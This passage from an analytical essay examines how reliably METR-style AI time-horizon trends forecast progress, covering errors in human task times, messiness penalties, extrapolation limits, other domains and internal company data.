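Progress may also be speeding up. Naam reports that METR found Anthropic's internal capability index rising 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and that METR judged AI-assisted research probably explained most of the acceleration. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. If horizons started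 doubling every two months, the 13.5 months would shrink to about 7.

### How errors in human times affect the trend

A time horizon depends on how long people take to do the tasks. If experts did every task in a fifth of the time METR's contractors took, all horizons would be a fifth as long, but the doubling time would stay the same.

Witkin argues that the errors aren't uniform, because he expects experts to save proportionally more time on long tasks than on short ones. This would make the doubling time longer. Suppose experts need 30 minutes for a task that METR lists as 1 hour, and 2 hours for a task that it lists as 16 hours. An improvement from 1 to 16 hours is four doublings by METR's times but only two by the experts'.

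Kwa and colleagues' work with SWE-bench Verified suggests the opposite. The benchmark includes estimates of how long each issue would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. For issues estimated at under 15 minutes, the typical estimate was 3.9 minutes, but METR's contractors averaged 33 minutes on four of them. For issues estimated at one to four hours, the typical estimate was 120 minutes, and the contractors averaged 132 on two of them. Familiarity with the code therefore seemed to save much more time on the short issues than on the long ones.

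Six issues are too few to settle the question, but the choice of times clearly affected the trend. With the engineers' estimates, horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon 7.2 times as long on METR's tasks as on SWE-bench Verified, while o1's was 0.8 times as long. Someone who measured the ratio only for GPT-4 and assumed it was constant would have misestimated o1's horizon by a factor of nine.

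*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. In the 2026 example, that factor is equivalent to about 5 months, compared with 1.4 months for a 10% change in the doubling time. The analysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger contractors. If METR did, the times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and horizons have grown faster than METR's chart suggests.

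Doublings of human time may also differ in how much difficulty they add. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling adds the same amount. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so the tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for models than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A constant difference in ability between benchmark and real work could therefore appear as a changing ratio between the two horizons. Before treating a growing ratio as evidence of slower progress, a forecaster should check whether either horizon was passing through the 2-to-30-minute range.

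### Whether progress is slower on messier tasks

METR's data allow a limited test of whether messiness affects how well agents perform or how quickly they improve. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier tasks of the same length. To compare trends, Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier half and a tidier half. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. They found no sign of a plateau, or of much slower progress, in the messier half.

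Equal rises in percentage points correspond only roughly to equal numbers of doublings in task length. To convert between them, we need to know how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope β of about 0.6 for its software tasks, so each doubling of task length divides the odds of success (the chance of success over the chance of failure) by about 1.8.

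Suppose success rose from 40% to 80% on the tidier tasks and from 10% to 50% on the messier ones. The odds of success rose sixfold on the tidier tasks, equivalent to 3.0 doublings of the horizon, and ninefold on the messier ones, equivalent to 3.7. A 40-point rise on the messier tasks could therefore mean that agents improved slightly faster on them, if they started from a low success rate.

Witkin argues that METR should lead with the messier half of its tasks, where no model exceeded 30% success. That is reasonable for a manager who wants to hand over untidy work today, but a forecaster has to convert the 30% into a delay. If the length curve predicted 50% success on those tasks, a 30% success rate would mean a horizon 2.7 times shorter. With the horizon doubling every four months, that would be a delay of less than six months.

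Witkin's figure would matter more for long-range forecasts if agents were also improving more slowly on messy tasks. METR's comparison can rule out only a large difference in improvement, and few of its short tasks are very messy. Suppose each half had 20 tasks under an hour, and success rates varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 35 points. The standard error of the difference in improvement could then be as high as 16 points, so a rise of 40 points in one half and 20 in the other could go undetected. The error would be smaller if the same tasks were unusually easy or hard for both old and new models. METR's merge study, which changed the standard of success instead, also gave only weak evidence of slower progress.

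Kwa and colleagues found little evidence of slower trends on somewhat more realistic tasks, but they didn't rule out meaningfully slower progress on the full range of work that software engineers do.

### Beyond the messiest test task

METR's line has the success rate falling by 8.1 percentage points for each additional point of messiness. The average task scores 3.2 for messiness and a research paper scores 9 to 15, so extending the line implies a success rate 47 to 96 percentage points lower on a research paper than on the average task. No task in the data can confirm or refute this, because the messiest one scores 8.

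Several assumptions that fit the tested range about equally well give different answers outside it. For an agent with a 50% chance of success on a task of average messiness, losing 8.1 percentage points is the same as dividing the odds of success by about 1.4, so we can also assume that each further point of messiness divides the odds by 1.4. Or we can assume that extra messiness has no further effect above 8, or that agents always fail there.

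| Assumption | Success at 8 | Success at 9 | Success at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1 points lost per point of messiness | 11% | 3% | Below zero |
| Odds divided by 1.4 per point | 17% | 13% | 2% |
| As above, with no further effect after 8 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| As above, with certain failure after 8 | 17% | 0% | 0% |

With β at 0.6, the second row implies that a task with a messiness of 8 has about the same success rate as a task of average messiness that is six times as long. The sixfold penalty on the time horizon in the 2026 example is therefore roughly the largest that METR's data can support. Extending the line gives a penalty of about ninefold at a score of 9 and about 83-fold at a score of 15, which would delay the forecast by 13 and 25 months. If agents always failed above a score of 8, no constant penalty would describe the delay, and the forecaster couldn't give a date.

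The 167-hour target is also far longer than any task in METR's suite. Long projects usually involve other people, but none of the tasks that Kwa and colleagues used required cooperation. A forecast for a month-long, very messy project therefore extrapolates in length and messiness at once, and the data don't show how the two combine at those values.

Adding a few tasks with scores of 9 to 12 would narrow these possibilities more than testing hundreds more tidy ones, though current agents should be able to complete some of the new tasks. In the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR had models design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR staff considered none of the evaluations useful. A success rate of zero shows that the models were weak at the task, but it is compatible with any penalty above some minimum, and it can't reveal progress until a model begins to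 succeed.

### When a feature's effect changes between models

A penalty measured on one generation of models may not apply to the next. Kwa and colleagues sorted a sample of failed attempts by cause. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed in 12 of its 31 failures, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32. But o1 gave up or submitted too early in 16 failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. A feature that leads an agent to repeat itself, such as an uninformative error message, would therefore probably have hurt GPT-4 more than o1. The comparison is rough because o1's failures came from harder tasks.

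Even task length can have less effect on difficulty for stronger models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, METR found that questions which take people longer were clearly harder for GPT-4 Turbo but only slightly harder for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on METR's software tasks, the effect of length was about the same for weak and strong models.

An apparent change in the effect of messiness can also come from the scale used to measure it. In the running example, the agent succeeds at 50% of long, tidy tasks and 10% of long, messy ones. Suppose a newer agent succeeds at 70% and 30%. The gap between tidy and messy tasks is 40 percentage points for both agents. But the older agent's odds of success are 9 times as high on tidy tasks as on messy ones, and the newer agent's are 5.4 times as high, so messiness has less effect on the newer agent's odds. Percentage points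 are even less informative at the extremes, because an agent that fails or completes every task has a gap of zero.

A forecaster with results from several generations can test for a change directly by fitting

log-odds of success = β · log₂(h / t) − γ · x − δ · x · y.

Here h is the model's horizon on tasks of average messiness, t is the length of the task, x is its messiness above the average, and y is the model's release date in years from some starting date. The term γ is the penalty per point of messiness at that starting date, and δ is the penalty's yearly increase. If δ is zero, messiness lowers the horizon by a constant factor. Progress on messy tasks is slower if δ is positive and faster if it is negative.

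For example, suppose horizons on average tasks double three times a year, β is 0.6 and δ is 0.1. For a task with a messiness of 8, which is 4.8 above METR's average, the horizon doubles 4.8 × 0.1 / 0.6 = 0.8 fewer times a year, or 2.2 times. Each doubling therefore takes 5.5 months instead of four.

The forecaster should run the old and new models on the same tasks, with similar tools and limits, or a change in the tasks could look like a change in the models. Release date varies only between models, so ten models provide ten dates, no matter how many tasks each one attempts. To get a realistic error for δ, the forecaster should resample whole models and whole families of tasks. It also helps to fit the equation without the newest generation and check how well it predicts that generation's results. If messy tasks turn out easier or harder than predicted, the forecaster shouldn't apply the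 old penalty to future models.

### Time horizons in other domains

METR's comparison of domains includes examples of both a lower level and a slower trend. It used nine existing benchmarks and data on Tesla's self-driving software. In early 2025, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, mathematics contests and software tasks, and these horizons doubled every two to six months.

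On visual computer use, where an agent clicks and types in ordinary programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but rose at a similar rate. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or a lag of 21 to 27 months at one doubling every four months, which agrees with METR's description of computer use as about two years behind.

There is little evidence for a constant factor in visual computer use. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, the main benchmark in this domain, so it had to assume that β was 0.6. METR also notes that no other benchmark in its comparison had such short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether domains like this would catch up or stagnate. The OSWorld paper attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. If one fault causes most of a gap, fixing it could remove much of the penalty at once, and a forecast that assumed a constant factor would then predict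 the improvement too late.

METR estimated a slower trend for self-driving, about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months, although it used a different method for this domain. At that rate, the 3.4 doublings in the 2026 example would take more than five and a half years.

In some domains, a time horizon isn't a useful measure. The length of a video barely affected how well models answered questions about it, and the price of a freelance coding job didn't significantly predict whether o1 could do it. A forecaster could still fit a horizon to such data, but a longer horizon wouldn't mean that the model could handle harder work.

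Epoch AI uses chess to illustrate the risk of extrapolating from the wrong domain. By a speculative conversion from playing strength to human time, chess programs had time horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s, when software could do very little office work. The trend in chess was real but did not predict progress in other domains, and applying a constant factor would not have corrected the extrapolation.

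METR acknowledges that nearly all of its evidence comes from benchmarks, which take little effort to run and score, so developers can easily train on them. It says it doesn't know how large the gap between benchmarks and real tasks is, or whether the gap is a constant factor or a difference in rate.

### What data from real work add

Using figures from inside AI companies, Naam calculates that agents could complete tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. He compares these with the task lengths predicted from general capability scores, which are 41 and 33 times longer. If these ratios stayed constant and task lengths doubled every four months, correcting for them would delay a forecast by 20 to 21 months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would make the delay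 longer.

Part of the gap may arise because the companies and METR use different people as a reference. In a small METR study, its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Naam also compares the companies' data with predicted rather than measured horizons, so an error in the prediction would change the gap.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports agents' estimated success on the company's research tasks at two dates. The last two rows of the table are a rough calculation from those figures, made by placing each group of tasks at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale and drawing the kind of curve METR uses through the two points.

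| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's recent trend. The 80% horizon barely rose, at a rate of one doubling in about 19 months. Success improved in both groups, but more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve and held down the horizon at high success rates. Naam's conclusion that real-world progress is slow relies on 80% horizons, so it could be compatible with rapid progress at 50%.

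The 80% values are much less reliable because they are far shorter than the two-hour tasks used to calculate them. If success on the longest tasks in October had been 32% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes instead of 16. A forecaster who needs an 80% horizon should use results on tasks of 5 to 60 minutes.

The work may also have changed between March and October. As agents improve, people may give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the progress. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves its models. To separate these effects, a company can run every new agent on a fixed set of old tickets to measure improvement in the agents, and also grade a fresh sample of current tickets to measure how they do on the work people now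 give them.

Distinguishing a constant penalty from a slower trend this way takes time. If the horizon doubles every four months on the benchmark and every eight months on the company's tickets, the gap grows by one doubling in eight months. If each measurement of the gap has a standard error of half a doubling, the company would need about 11 months between two measurements to be reasonably sure that the gap was growing. For a target 13.5 months away, most of the forecast period would be over by then, so an earlier forecast should give one date assuming a constant penalty and another assuming a slower trend.
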